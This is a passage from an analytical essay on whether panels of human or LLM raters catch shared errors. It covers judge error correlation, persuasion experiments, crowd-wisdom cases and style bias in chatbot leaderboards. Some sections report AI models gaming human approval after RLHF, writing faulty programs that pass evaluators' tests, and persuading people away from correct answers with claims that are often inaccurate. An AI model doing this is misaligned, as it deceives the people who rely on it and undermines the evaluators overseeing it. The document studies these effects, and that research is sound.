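Choosing judges from different developers reduces error correlation only slightly. In Kohli's panel, pairs of models from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Asking one model repeatedly produces even more correlated errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for panels made up entirely of one Qwen3 model, so even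 a very large panel would be worth barely more than one judge.

Lower correlation is also worth less than it looks if the judges are inaccurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether the same claims are true. If each judge wrongly accepts a fraction *p* of false claims, both accept the same false claim with probability

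$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap added by correlation. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but they still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8%. With another way of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The formula shows why accuracy can matter more than low correlation. Two judges who each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, jointly accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%, while lowering each judge's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

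Li and colleagues found that replacing some of a panel's most accurate judges with less accurate ones that made different mistakes could improve the majority verdict. They started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced at most two with models that ranked 15th or lower for accuracy. The majority became 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and the panel's errors became more varied. They needed the correct labels to find the right replacements.

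### When wrong answers scatter

Consensus among models can work well even when their errors are highly correlated. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had models from different developers solve the same problem once each, without seeing one another's work, and used their most common answer to choose among 12 candidate solutions that one model had written. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this method picked the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for taking the most common answer among the 12 candidates and 30.0% for asking a single model to score them. Consensus beat both methods on all seven benchmarks, though on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its lead over the candidates' most common answer was too small to be statistically reliable.

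The error correlation between models from different developers was 0.47, higher than in Kohli's main test. It was 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.68 for repeated attempts by one model. Consensus still helped because a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers. Two models that both fail usually give different wrong answers, which don't form a majority.

Liu's model of the panel separates failing together from failing in the same way. It uses the models' average accuracy *a*, their error correlation ρ, and the probability *s* that a model that errs gives the most popular wrong answer. The probability that all *M* models agree on that wrong answer is

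$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

The product is the probability that every model is wrong, and $s^M$ is the probability that they all then give the same wrong answer. Four models that are each right 60% of the time and have an error correlation of 0.47 are all wrong on 17.9% of problems, compared with 2.6% if their errors were independent. If a model that errs gives the popular wrong answer half the time, the panel is unanimously wrong on only 1.1% of problems. If only one wrong answer is possible, *s* is 1 and the panel is unanimously wrong on 17.9%.

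A rater who compares two answers has only one wrong choice, so all the raters who err choose the same answer. Much of the data for RLHF comes from such comparisons, which have none of the protection that a panel gets when errors scatter across several wrong answers.

Liu calls the rate of unanimous wrong answers the shared-error floor, because counting votes cannot detect them. The rate was zero on two sets of 30 competition problems, 0.4% on a larger mathematics benchmark, 4.0% on olympiad problems, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In one GPQA case, every model gave a quantity in the usual textbook unit instead of the one the question called for. Unanimous answers from four models were right 99.5% of the time on the larger mathematics benchmark, but 77% of the time on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro.

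Liu's and Kohli's results conflict less than they seem to. Liu mainly compares consensus with resampling or self-scoring by one model, while Kohli compares it with the best judge on the panel. Liu acknowledges that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal. Liu's panel members also never read the candidate answers, so an answer's style couldn't sway them. A rater who knew the date of the Suez Canal and wrote it down before reading either answer would have similar protection.

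### The chance that everyone is wrong at once

The effective number summarises how errors are related between pairs of raters, so it can't be used to work out how often the whole panel fails together. Chen (2026) explains this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* with a classical result from probability theory. The table shows three ways the mistakes could be distributed if three raters each mislabel 200 of 1,000 items.

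| Raters who are wrong | Independent errors | Two are never wrong without the third | All three are never wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 items | 480 items | 520 items |
| One | 384 | 480 | 360 |
| Two | 96 | 0 | 120 |
| Three | 8 | 40 | 0 |

In every column, any two raters are both wrong on 40 items, exactly the number expected if their errors were independent. All the pairwise correlations are therefore zero, and the formula gives three effective raters each time. Yet the panels make 8, 40 and 0 unanimous mistakes, and their majorities are wrong on 104, 40 and 120 items. The panel in the middle column has the fewest wrong majorities but the most unanimous mistakes, so a developer who trusted unanimity would do worst with the panel whose majority vote is most accurate.

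The gap can be much wider in a large panel. Chen considers a pool in which a few items fool every rater and errors on the rest are independent. Suppose 5% of items fool every rater, and raters are wrong on 20% of the others. The correlation between two raters' errors is 0.17, so the effective number of raters cannot exceed six. Six independent raters with the same overall error rate would all be wrong on about 0.02% of items, but in this pool a panel of any size is unanimously wrong on at least 5%.

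A persuasive style could produce such a pattern if it fooled nearly everyone on a small set of items and had no effect on the rest. To check for this, a developer would have to use items with known answers and count how often all the panel's members are wrong at once. Chen shows that this rate also limits the accuracy of any method that returns one member's answer. If all members are wrong on the same 5% of items, such a method can be right on at most 95%.

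### What counts as the correct label

Counting shared errors requires a correct label for each item, and mistakes in those labels can look like mistakes by the raters. Chen first reported that 67 models had all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions. In September 2026, Chen's project page, *CO · FAILURE*, published an audit that traced all 17 failures to the evaluation. Sixteen were grading defects, such as a reference answer of "864 inches²" that no response could match, and one was a truncated answer. After correction, there were no questions that every model failed. The correction removes the original evidence for a shared blind spot but doesn't affect the mathematical argument.

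Afrin and Shihab show why this is a general problem. When a developer subtracts an inaccurate measure of quality from every rater's score, the measure's error enters all the calculated errors, just as a shared error would. Suppose the true correlation between raters' errors is 0.1, and the measure's errors are independent of the raters' errors and have half the variance of a single rater's. The calculated correlation is then 0.4, and the apparent ceiling on the effective number of raters falls from 10 to 2.5.

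Some of the shared errors that Kohli found may come from poor reference labels. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 36 of those came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the judges' supposedly wrong label. But poor labels probably don't explain most of the correlation. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent judges, and RewardBench, which has fixed correct choices, gave an even lower number.

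For human panels, the choice of correct label has the opposite effect. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, depending on the dataset, roughly twice the figure for the models. For this estimate, Kohli drew ten labels per item from the labels of 100 people and again treated the majority choice of those same 100 people as correct. This test can't detect an error that most people share. If 80 of the 100 misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading becomes the correct label, and the 20 people who read it properly count as wrong, as would a language model that read it properly.

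In the example of the thousand items, 70% of raters prefer the worse answer on the 200 persuasive items, so a large human majority would label the worse answer correct. Measured against that majority, a rater would seem to be right 74% of the time instead of 66%. The correlation between raters' errors would seem to be 0.002 instead of 0.14, and a panel of seven would seem to be worth 6.9 independent raters instead of 3.8. A very large panel would seem to be right on every item, including the 200 on which it chose the worse answer.

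## How uniformly people are swayed by the same persuasive style

In the thousand-item example, a very large panel got every persuasive item wrong because 70% of raters preferred the worse answer. The case against panels therefore depends on what share of people a persuasive answer misleads.

The share misled on an item is the fraction of the whole pool of raters who would choose the worse answer if asked. It includes people who would have been wrong even without the persuasive wording, because their votes count too. A large panel fails once this share passes one half.

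Experiments on persuasion usually report an average effect instead, the difference between people who saw a message and people who didn't. The same average effect can change the accuracy of a majority vote a lot or very little, depending on how many raters would otherwise have been right. Suppose a persuasive style lowers the fraction of raters who are right by eight percentage points. If that fraction falls from 55% to 47%, the accuracy of a 25-rater majority drops from about 0.69 to 0.38. With a fall from 80% to 72%, the majority's accuracy drops only from above 0.999 to 0.99.

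An average effect also doesn't show how many people changed their minds. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) sorts people into those who already agree, those the message can't persuade, those it persuades, and contrarians it drives the other way. The average effect is the share of people persuaded minus the share of contrarians. An eight-point effect might mean that the message persuades 8% and repels nobody, or that it persuades 20% and repels 12%. If 45% of raters were wrong beforehand, 53% are wrong afterwards in both cases. Contrarians protect a panel only if they are nearly as numerous as the people the style persuades.

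Scores on a scale are even harder to translate into votes. An average shift of eight points out of 100 could come from everyone moving eight points, or from a tenth of people moving 80 points. In the first case, only people who started within eight points of the middle would change sides.

### Different groups, similar shifts

The best-known argument that persuasion works evenly comes from political science. In a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) argues that people who disagree about politics still change their views in the same direction, and by about the same amount, when they receive the same information. A typical newspaper column or video advertisement moves opinion by around five percentage points, and a third to a half of that change remains after ten days. The finished book (2022) draws on 23 randomised experiments, according to Coppock's profile page at EGAP, a research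 network.

In one of these experiments, some participants read a column by US senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, and then all of them rated the idea from 1 to 7. Coppock and two colleagues ran it on about 1,000 online workers and again on policy professionals, such as congressional staff, journalists and lawyers. Democrats and Republicans started more than a point apart among the online workers and about two and a half points apart among the professionals. Yet both parties in both samples moved towards the flat tax by half a point to a full point.

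Coppock concedes that a large enough experiment can easily refute the strong version of his thesis, in which information affects everyone identically. The weak version is only that a message doesn't move groups in opposite directions, and none of the experiments in his book found a case where one did. But the experiments compare group averages. Nobody can observe how the same person would have answered both with and without the message, so individuals within each party may have reacted very differently.

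Other political scientists raised further doubts in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023). Jamie Druckman pointed out that the book doesn't explore differences in people's ability and motivation to think a message through. John Sides asked whether persuasion is still parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. That inequality matters little for a panel. If a style lowers accuracy by four points in half the pool and by twelve in the other half, the pool's average accuracy still falls by eight points.

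Sides also objected that the book sets aside group cues, which tell people what their own group thinks. This objection matters more for panels, because a cue can move two groups in opposite directions. An answer that says a tax plan came from one party might win over that party's supporters and put off its opponents, so some of their errors would cancel out in the vote.

There is some evidence that AI persuades some people more than others. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 1,523 participants, language models argued for one side of a policy question. People changed their views less when the model argued against their own party. This evidence is modest, since a pilot study had pointed the other way and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests only when all the data were pooled. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs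 Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), warnings that ChatGPT was politically biased made it less persuasive about economic misconceptions. Their effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, or between people who trusted AI more and less.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people across four experiments. In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. In the first two experiments, the AI models moved opinion an average of 13.9 points more than the control chat did, while elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it 8.3 points more.

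The AI models' lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, where it ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. The lead was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how evenly the AI itself moved people. The paper's main text reports how much individual persuaders differed in effectiveness, but not how much individual listeners differed in their response.

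One of its results comes closer to measuring the share of people misled. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The AI failed to convert about half of the initial opponents, so its effect was far from uniform, but it could still be enough to overturn a vote. If 60% of a pool started out opposed and 48% of them switched, only 31% of the pool would remain opposed, assuming nobody moved the other way.

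The AI models seem to have persuaded people by making many checkable claims, about 37 per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the models to messages of human length at human speed, the number fell to about 12 and the models lost their lead over the best debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and a higher share of false claims barely affected whether people felt that their partner had made things up. Packing a conversation with claims can therefore act as a persuasive style, because it seems to work about as well when the claims are wrong.

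Among the people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to help a rating panel, because its members usually give their labels right after reading.

The setting also makes a large difference. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested covert persuasion about a universal basic income in a chatbot that people used over several weeks. The effect was small, and most differences between subgroups were too small to distinguish from chance. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings to bring up the subject were no more affected than others. A rater's task is more like the focused conversations than this setting, because a rater has to read the answer to judge it.

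Inferring choices from shifts in opinion is also risky. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI conversations made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. A persuasive style could therefore change which answer raters pick while barely changing what they believe, or the reverse.

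A system could try to overcome differences between people by tailoring its message to each of them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether this works. One study found that tailored messages were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects. A panel gives some protection against tailoring because all its members read the same text, which can't be tailored to each of them at once.

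### Talking people out of the right answer

Political proposals have no correct answer, so these experiments can't show how many people end up wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions with correct answers in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* A typical question asks whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the water (it falls). Participants answered 30 such two-option questions and stated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. The main results come from the fifth conversation, in which the model always argued against the participant's own answer.

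In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about. In the first, the model persuaded 82% of participants when it argued for the wrong answer and 76% when it argued for the right one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of people this unsure would have switched anyway. In the second experiment, participants didn't learn whether their answers were right, and the model persuaded 89% of them. Again, it made no detectable difference whether the model argued for the right answer.

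The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test for the model because the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Among those who received no feedback on their answers, the model still persuaded 44% to abandon the right answer. When a message stated the wrong answer without giving reasons, 16% to 19% switched, so the explanation seems to have had more effect than the claim alone.

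The fourth experiment recruited participants online and compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human persuaders who had no special training. When arguing for the wrong answer on questions that participants had answered with about 90% confidence, the model succeeded in 63% of cases and the humans in 33%. If every item misled exactly that share of raters, a majority vote of 25 raters would be right about 9% of the time against the model and 96% against the humans.

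Feedback helped participants a good deal, though raters of open-ended answers seldom get it. In the third experiment, when participants learned after each conversation that the model had been wrong, its success rate fell to 21% in the fifth conversation.

Confidence also helped people resist wrong arguments, but mainly when their initial answer was right. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimated that a model arguing for a wrong answer would persuade 82% of people who held the right answer with 50% confidence, and 60% of those who held it with 90% confidence. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

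These percentages are averages over many questions, since each participant discussed a different selection, and the questions varied widely. In one, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day ten, and the participant has to say when the jar was half full. The wrong answer, day five, was so hard to defend that the model stopped arguing for it in 54% of the conversations in which it was supposed to do so. But the false answer was easier to defend than the true one when the question was whether 0.999… equals 1. The share of participants misled therefore depends partly on the question, and a panel may be reliable on one question but very unreliable on another.

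The experiments probably overstate how persuasive a written answer can be, because the model could respond to each person's doubts and its instructions allowed it to lie. Participants also earned nothing extra for being right.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In an earlier, much-cited study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks. People judged the models' work from before and after training, without talking to the models. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was right, and they could see the model's argument for one of the answers. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test inputs.

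Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The false positive rate rose in all three versions of the experiment. This rate is the share of evaluators who accept a wrong answer, averaged over a set of wrong answers. The last two columns of the table convert it into a panel's accuracy, on the assumption that every wrong answer misleads the same share of evaluators.

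| Task | Share misled before training | After training | Majority of 25 is right before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model specific to the task | 41% | 65% | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Story questions, general reward model | 47% | 70% | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Programs | 30% | 48% | 0.98 | 0.58 |

That assumption matters because an average of 65% could also mean that every evaluator accepts the same 65% of wrong answers and rejects the rest. A panel would then judge 35% of the wrong answers correctly, the same as a single evaluator. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but Wen and colleagues do not state how many evaluators judged each answer, and their averages don't show where it falls.

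Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two versions with story questions, and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few susceptible people didn't produce the result on their own. The other evaluators may also have been affected. Each person judged a limited number of answers, so some error rates would have fallen by chance even if training had affected everyone equally.

For the programming task, there is also a measure of agreement. Two evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63, and an evaluator's verdict had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program really was correct. If evaluators had nothing in common except the truth, the correlation between two verdicts would be only 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Removing the part that the truth explains gives

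$$\frac{0.63 - 0.24}{1 - 0.24} \approx 0.51$$

At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth about two independent evaluators. This rough estimate comes from a group of ten, but it is close to the figures for language models used as judges.

The programmers worked separately, but their checks may have failed together because they had the same gap. In a pilot study, the programmers wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. After training, the model wrote faulty programs that could pass every test an evaluator tried. Its programs were also harder to read, which left evaluators more dependent on their tests.

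Wen and colleagues presented these results as a consequence of ordinary RLHF, but researchers who later inspected the code disputed that. For the story questions, the reward model never saw the story, so it could reward correct answers only by luck. The model in training saw only the opening of the story, which in about 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. For the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

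The critics then repeated the experiment that used story questions and the general reward model. They used a newer language model, gave it and the reward model the whole story, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to more than 70%, and the sign of approval gaming disappeared. Wen and colleagues replied that they had shortened the stories to imitate raters without time to read a long document, and that many developers also have to shorten their inputs.

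The critique seriously weakens the claim that normal training leads to misleading answers, at least for story questions. It weakens the evidence about people less, because the critics didn't repeat the human tests, and their objections concern how the model came to write such answers, not how evaluators reacted to them. Whatever the cause, the trained model's wrong answers fooled most evaluators more often.

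### What could make raters err on different items

A panel benefits from differences between raters only if those differences change the share misled. Let $m_i$ be the share misled on item *i*, and $\bar m$ its average over all items. Two raters picked at random are both wrong on item *i* with probability $m_i^2$. Averaged over the items, this exceeds $\bar m^2$, the value for independent errors, by exactly the variance of $m_i$. The correlation between two raters' errors is therefore

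$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(m_i)}{\bar m\,(1-\bar m)}$$

In the thousand-item example, the share of raters misled is 25% on ordinary items and 70% on persuasive ones, which gives the correlation of 0.14 found earlier. If the share were the same on every item, the correlation would be zero, but the panel could still be unreliable. If 65% of raters were misled on every item, the majority would be wrong on nearly all of them.

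Suppose two in five raters in that example fell for persuasive answers only 20% of the time and did as well as the others on ordinary items. The share of raters misled on persuasive items would drop from 70% to 50%, and the correlation from 0.14 to 0.05. With any more of these raters, a very large panel would get the persuasive items right, but such raters are hard to find.

Choosing raters by personality would help only a little. Jones and colleagues found that the trait most clearly linked to resistance was need for cognition, the inclination to think hard. Each additional standard deviation of this trait lowered the model's success by 3.9 percentage points. If a developer chose only raters one standard deviation above average, and the same figure applied, the share misled on the persuasive items would fall from 70% to 66% and the correlation from 0.14 to 0.12.

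General expertise has also protected people less than one might expect. Participants who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at first, but the model persuaded them just as easily. Coppock's policy professionals moved about as far as the online workers did. Neither result rules out a benefit from real specialists, since the first relies on self-ratings and the second concerns opinions. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability.

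The effect of confidence among people who were right suggests that knowing the particular answer is more useful. A historian may know when the Suez Canal opened and still be persuaded by a bad argument about a canoe. Raters who know different things will therefore resist persuasion on different items, which makes their errors less correlated. But the majority's judgment improves only if enough raters know the answer to the same item, and persuasive wrong answers are most dangerous on questions that most people can't answer.

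Differences in prior beliefs can similarly make raters' errors less alike. A rater who distrusts an answer's conclusion has a reason to look for flaws, which fits the finding that people changed their views less when a model argued against their party. A developer could recruit raters with opposing views on contested political questions. This would help less with a sorting program or the date of a canal, because few people have strong prior feelings about them.

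Giving raters more time may help, but there is little evidence that it does. The evaluators of story questions used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and still made more mistakes. Wen and colleagues kept the time limits fixed, so their experiment doesn't show whether a much longer limit, such as an hour, would have helped. Raters would need to spend the extra time on checks that other raters don't make.

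## What large crowds of raters have got right and wrong

The persuasion experiments tested individuals, so how a panel would have done on the same questions has to be calculated. Researchers have also compared the verdicts of real crowds with an outside standard, such as a weight, a final score or an exam mark. Some of these crowds came very close, but others missed badly even though their members had worked just as separately.

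### An ox, a strip of paper and a book

The best-known success comes from a 1907 paper by the English scientist Francis Galton. Nearly 800 visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth each wrote down a guess at the weight of an ox, and their collective estimate was less than 1% too high.

Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, asked the same 139 students at the University of São Paulo to guess independently the length of a strip of paper and the number of pages in a book, then averaged the guesses for each. The mean guess for the strip was 22.0 cm, 1.8% off the true length of 22.4 cm. The mean guess for the book was 561 pages, 28.4% off the true count of 784.

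An identity links the error of a mean to the errors behind it:

$$(\text{error of the mean})^2 = \text{average squared individual error} - \text{variance of the guesses}$$

The students' typical error on the strip (the square root of the average squared error) was about 3.5 cm, and averaging their guesses cut it to 0.4 cm. Their typical error on the book was about 300 pages, and averaging cut it only to 223. Averaging helped more with the strip because those guesses fell on both sides of the truth and cancelled out, while the students tended to underestimate the book's page count.

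The identity guarantees that a crowd's squared error never exceeds the average squared error of its members, but this guarantee is weak because it also holds for the book. It also doesn't imply that more varied guesses make a crowd more accurate, because those guesses may also be further from the truth. When Nobre and Fontanari drew thousands of random groups from 105 students who had guessed the number of sweets in a jar, the spread of a group's guesses was almost unrelated to its accuracy.

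The jar held 636 sweets, and the mean guess was 531. A group of five had a 14% chance of coming within 5% of the right number, the highest of any group size. Even a single student had a better chance than a group of 20 or more, because the mean of a large group settled near 531. With the strip of paper, each additional student raised the chance of a close estimate.

Professional forecasters make systematic errors too. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined almost 10,000 sets of economic forecasts from a long-running survey of American economists. The mean forecast beat every individual forecaster less than 2% of the time, and it beat most of them less than 70% of the time. In simulations where forecasters had no systematic error, the mean beat most of them practically every time. Reia and Fontanari conclude that crowd wisdom is famous because people pay selective attention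 to its successes. That is a little harsh, since averaging is still sensible for someone who can't tell which forecaster is best. But a crowd's success at guessing the weight of an ox is a poor guide to how well a crowd will do on a question nobody has checked.

### Fact-checking from a headline

Judging the news is closer to rating a chatbot's answers, because headline writers want readers to believe them. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,128 Americans through an online labour market. Each person rated the accuracy of 20 articles, drawn at random from 207 that Facebook's algorithms had selected, mostly because they looked doubtful or were spreading widely. The raters saw only the headline and opening lines. Three professional fact-checkers independently researched every article, and their ratings served as the standard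 of truth.

The professional fact-checkers agreed with one another only moderately. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings was 0.62, and all three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) 49% of the time. Allen and colleagues formed panels with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and compared each panel's mean rating with the mean of the three fact-checkers. When raters could see who had published an article, the correlation was 0.58 for a panel of eight and 0.66 for a panel of 22. Without that information, it was 0.57 for a panel of 12.

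A panel of 22 people who had read a headline came close to matching one professional who had researched the story, which is a striking result for raters who spent about 36 seconds on each article. The panel's correlation of 0.66 is higher than the professionals' 0.62, but it was measured against the mean of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy than the single fact-checker's ratings used for the 0.62. If the three professionals' ratings varied equally, a correlation of 0.66 with their mean corresponds to about 0.57 with one of them.

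Performance had mostly levelled off at 26 raters. Given one article that the fact-checkers considered true and one that they didn't, a panel of that size rated the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and between 74% and 78% for the rest. Using only the more politically knowledgeable half of the raters didn't significantly improve a panel of 26, but it roughly halved the number of people needed to match the correlation between fact-checkers.

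Two features of the task helped the panels. Partisan errors tend to run in opposite directions, so they partly cancel out in a balanced panel. Allen and colleagues note that this depends on American politics, where the two camps are about equal in size, and warn that elsewhere a majority could rate falsehoods about a minority as true. The headlines were also mostly implausible, so readers' first impressions helped them judge whether a story was true. Readers get no such clue from a fluent paragraph that gives the wrong year for the Suez Canal. Allen and colleagues couldn't audit how Facebook chose the articles, but their panels did even better on headlines researchers had picked for an earlier study.

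### Betting on the favourite

In American football, the stronger team usually wins, so bookmakers use a point spread to make bets more even. If the spread is seven points, a bet on the favourite pays only if that team wins by more than seven. A bet on the underdog pays if that team wins the game, or loses by fewer than seven.

Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, had football fans bet more than $20,000 over a season. The researchers had raised the point spreads so that bets on the favourite would usually lose. According to the publisher's press release, *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), the fans still chose the favourite 89% of the time. When the researchers told bettors about the raised spreads, the figure fell only to 83%.

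These fans had money at stake and learned the result of every game, yet their bias grew as the season went on. Simmons and colleagues suggest that people explain their successes and failures in ways that reinforce their intuitions. For example, a bettor can credit a win to good judgement and blame a loss on a fumble. Learning the right answer doesn't always correct a shared error, although it helped people resist a misleading chatbot in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

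Simmons explains the mistake in the Data Colada post *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*. People form a first impression by answering an easier question, which team will win, and they rarely talk themselves out of it. Experts made the mistake too. When staff and students of the Wharton business school competed to predict games against the spread, all of Simmons's colleagues in the contest picked significantly more favourites than underdogs.

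Loyalty to famous teams can't be the whole explanation either. Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2019), in *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence*, gave 248 people three statistics about each of two unnamed basketball teams and asked them to bet against a spread. Each person judged 11 of the 44 games, so about 62 people judged each game. The majority chose the favourite in 34 games, and the favourite beat the spread in 26. Because favourites happened to do well in this sample, people's habit of backing them did them little harm. But the share of people who backed a favourite had no significant relation to whether it beat the spread. People backed favourites more often in the games where they had been quickest to name the likely winner, so they seem to have been swayed by how easily an answer came to mind.

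Having more bettors doesn't seem to correct the bias towards favourites. Shank, in *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, found that the share of bets on the favourite rises with the number of people betting on a game. Games that attract more bettors may differ from others in many ways, so this doesn't show that a larger crowd causes more bias.

Changing the question did make fans' predictions more accurate. Simmons and colleagues asked them to estimate how many points one team would win by, instead of asking them to choose a side against the spread, and the predictions were no longer biased toward favourites. Suppose the spread is ten points and most fans expect the favourite to win by about six. Their estimate implies a bet on the underdog, but many would still choose the favourite if asked to pick a side, because they think about which team is stronger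 and ignore the margin they expect.

Raters asked "Which answer is better?" may make the same substitution and judge which answer reads better, because that is easier. A developer could instead ask them to write down when the Suez Canal opened, or to list the factual errors in each answer, and then work out a preference from their replies. This is an extrapolation from football, and asking for estimates doesn't always prevent bias. The students' guesses about the book were estimates too, and they were badly biased. A better question helps only when raters know or can find out something that they would overlook if asked the old one.

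### Rating teachers

Universities ask students to rate their teachers near the end of a course, average the ratings, and use them in decisions about hiring, promotion and dismissal. The best test of whether these ratings reflect learning is a course with many parallel classes that have different teachers but the same syllabus and final exam. If students learn more from teachers they rate highly, classes that give higher ratings should also get higher exam marks.

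An influential 1981 review by Cohen seemed to confirm this, with a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and learning. Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, traced much of that figure to very small studies. Two 1953 studies of only five psychology classes each, for example, found correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. With so few classes, chance can produce almost any result, and journals are more likely to publish the significant ones.

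Uttl and colleagues then collected 97 studies and corrected for this bias. The correlation fell to 0.12, so ratings accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in learning between classes, compared with about 18% on Cohen's figure. In the studies that adjusted for students' ability or prior knowledge, the correlation was −0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Researchers' conflicts of interest may explain part of the earlier optimism. Uttl, Cnudde and White (2019), in *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, found that researchers with ties to companies that sell rating systems had reported the largest correlations, while those with no identifiable conflict had found correlations at or near zero.

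A single exam may not capture a teacher's long-term effect. Kornell and Hausman (2016), in *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?*, reviewed studies that measured learning twice. Students of highly rated teachers did best on tests at the end of the course, which fits poorly with the near-zero correlations. But students of teachers with relatively low ratings did better in later, related courses. Kornell and Hausman speculate that making a course difficult in productive ways lowers ratings and improves learning. If so, student ratings can mislead a university that wants its students to gain lasting knowledge.

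Critics of student ratings argue that the response students share is mainly satisfaction, which depends on expected grades, the subject and the teacher's accent as well as on teaching. Adding more students would not fix this, because a class average already removes much of what is peculiar to each student and leaves largely the shared response.

### Votes on chatbots

The crowds that succeeded were those whose members' first impressions were a good guide to the question. Neither the size of the crowds nor the separation of their members explains the difference. Headlines that seem implausible are often false, but a strong team doesn't usually beat an inflated point spread, and students don't necessarily learn more from a course they enjoy. On chatbot voting sites, the first impression includes the answer's length and layout.

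Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, had collected more than 240,000 votes by early 2024. Visitors vote alone, on answers to their own questions, so they have little chance to copy one another. The site turns their votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. When the group adjusted the ranking for answer length and markdown, the code that produces headings, lists and bold type, the order of the models changed. It concluded that style had a strong effect.

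The correction adds a term for style to the formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \beta z)}}$$

Here *z* measures how much longer or more heavily formatted answer A is than answer B, and β is the weight that voters give to that difference. Fitting β and the models' scores to the votes at the same time gives scores that apply when two answers have the same style.

The correction becomes more necessary as the number of votes grows, because extra votes reduce random error but not bias. One of two equally good models might win 52.6% of the votes because it uses more bold type, an edge of the size measured on the French site Compar:IA. After 100 votes, that lead would fall within the margin of error, about ten percentage points either way. After 10,000 votes, the margin would be one point, and the model that uses more bold type would rank first with high confidence.

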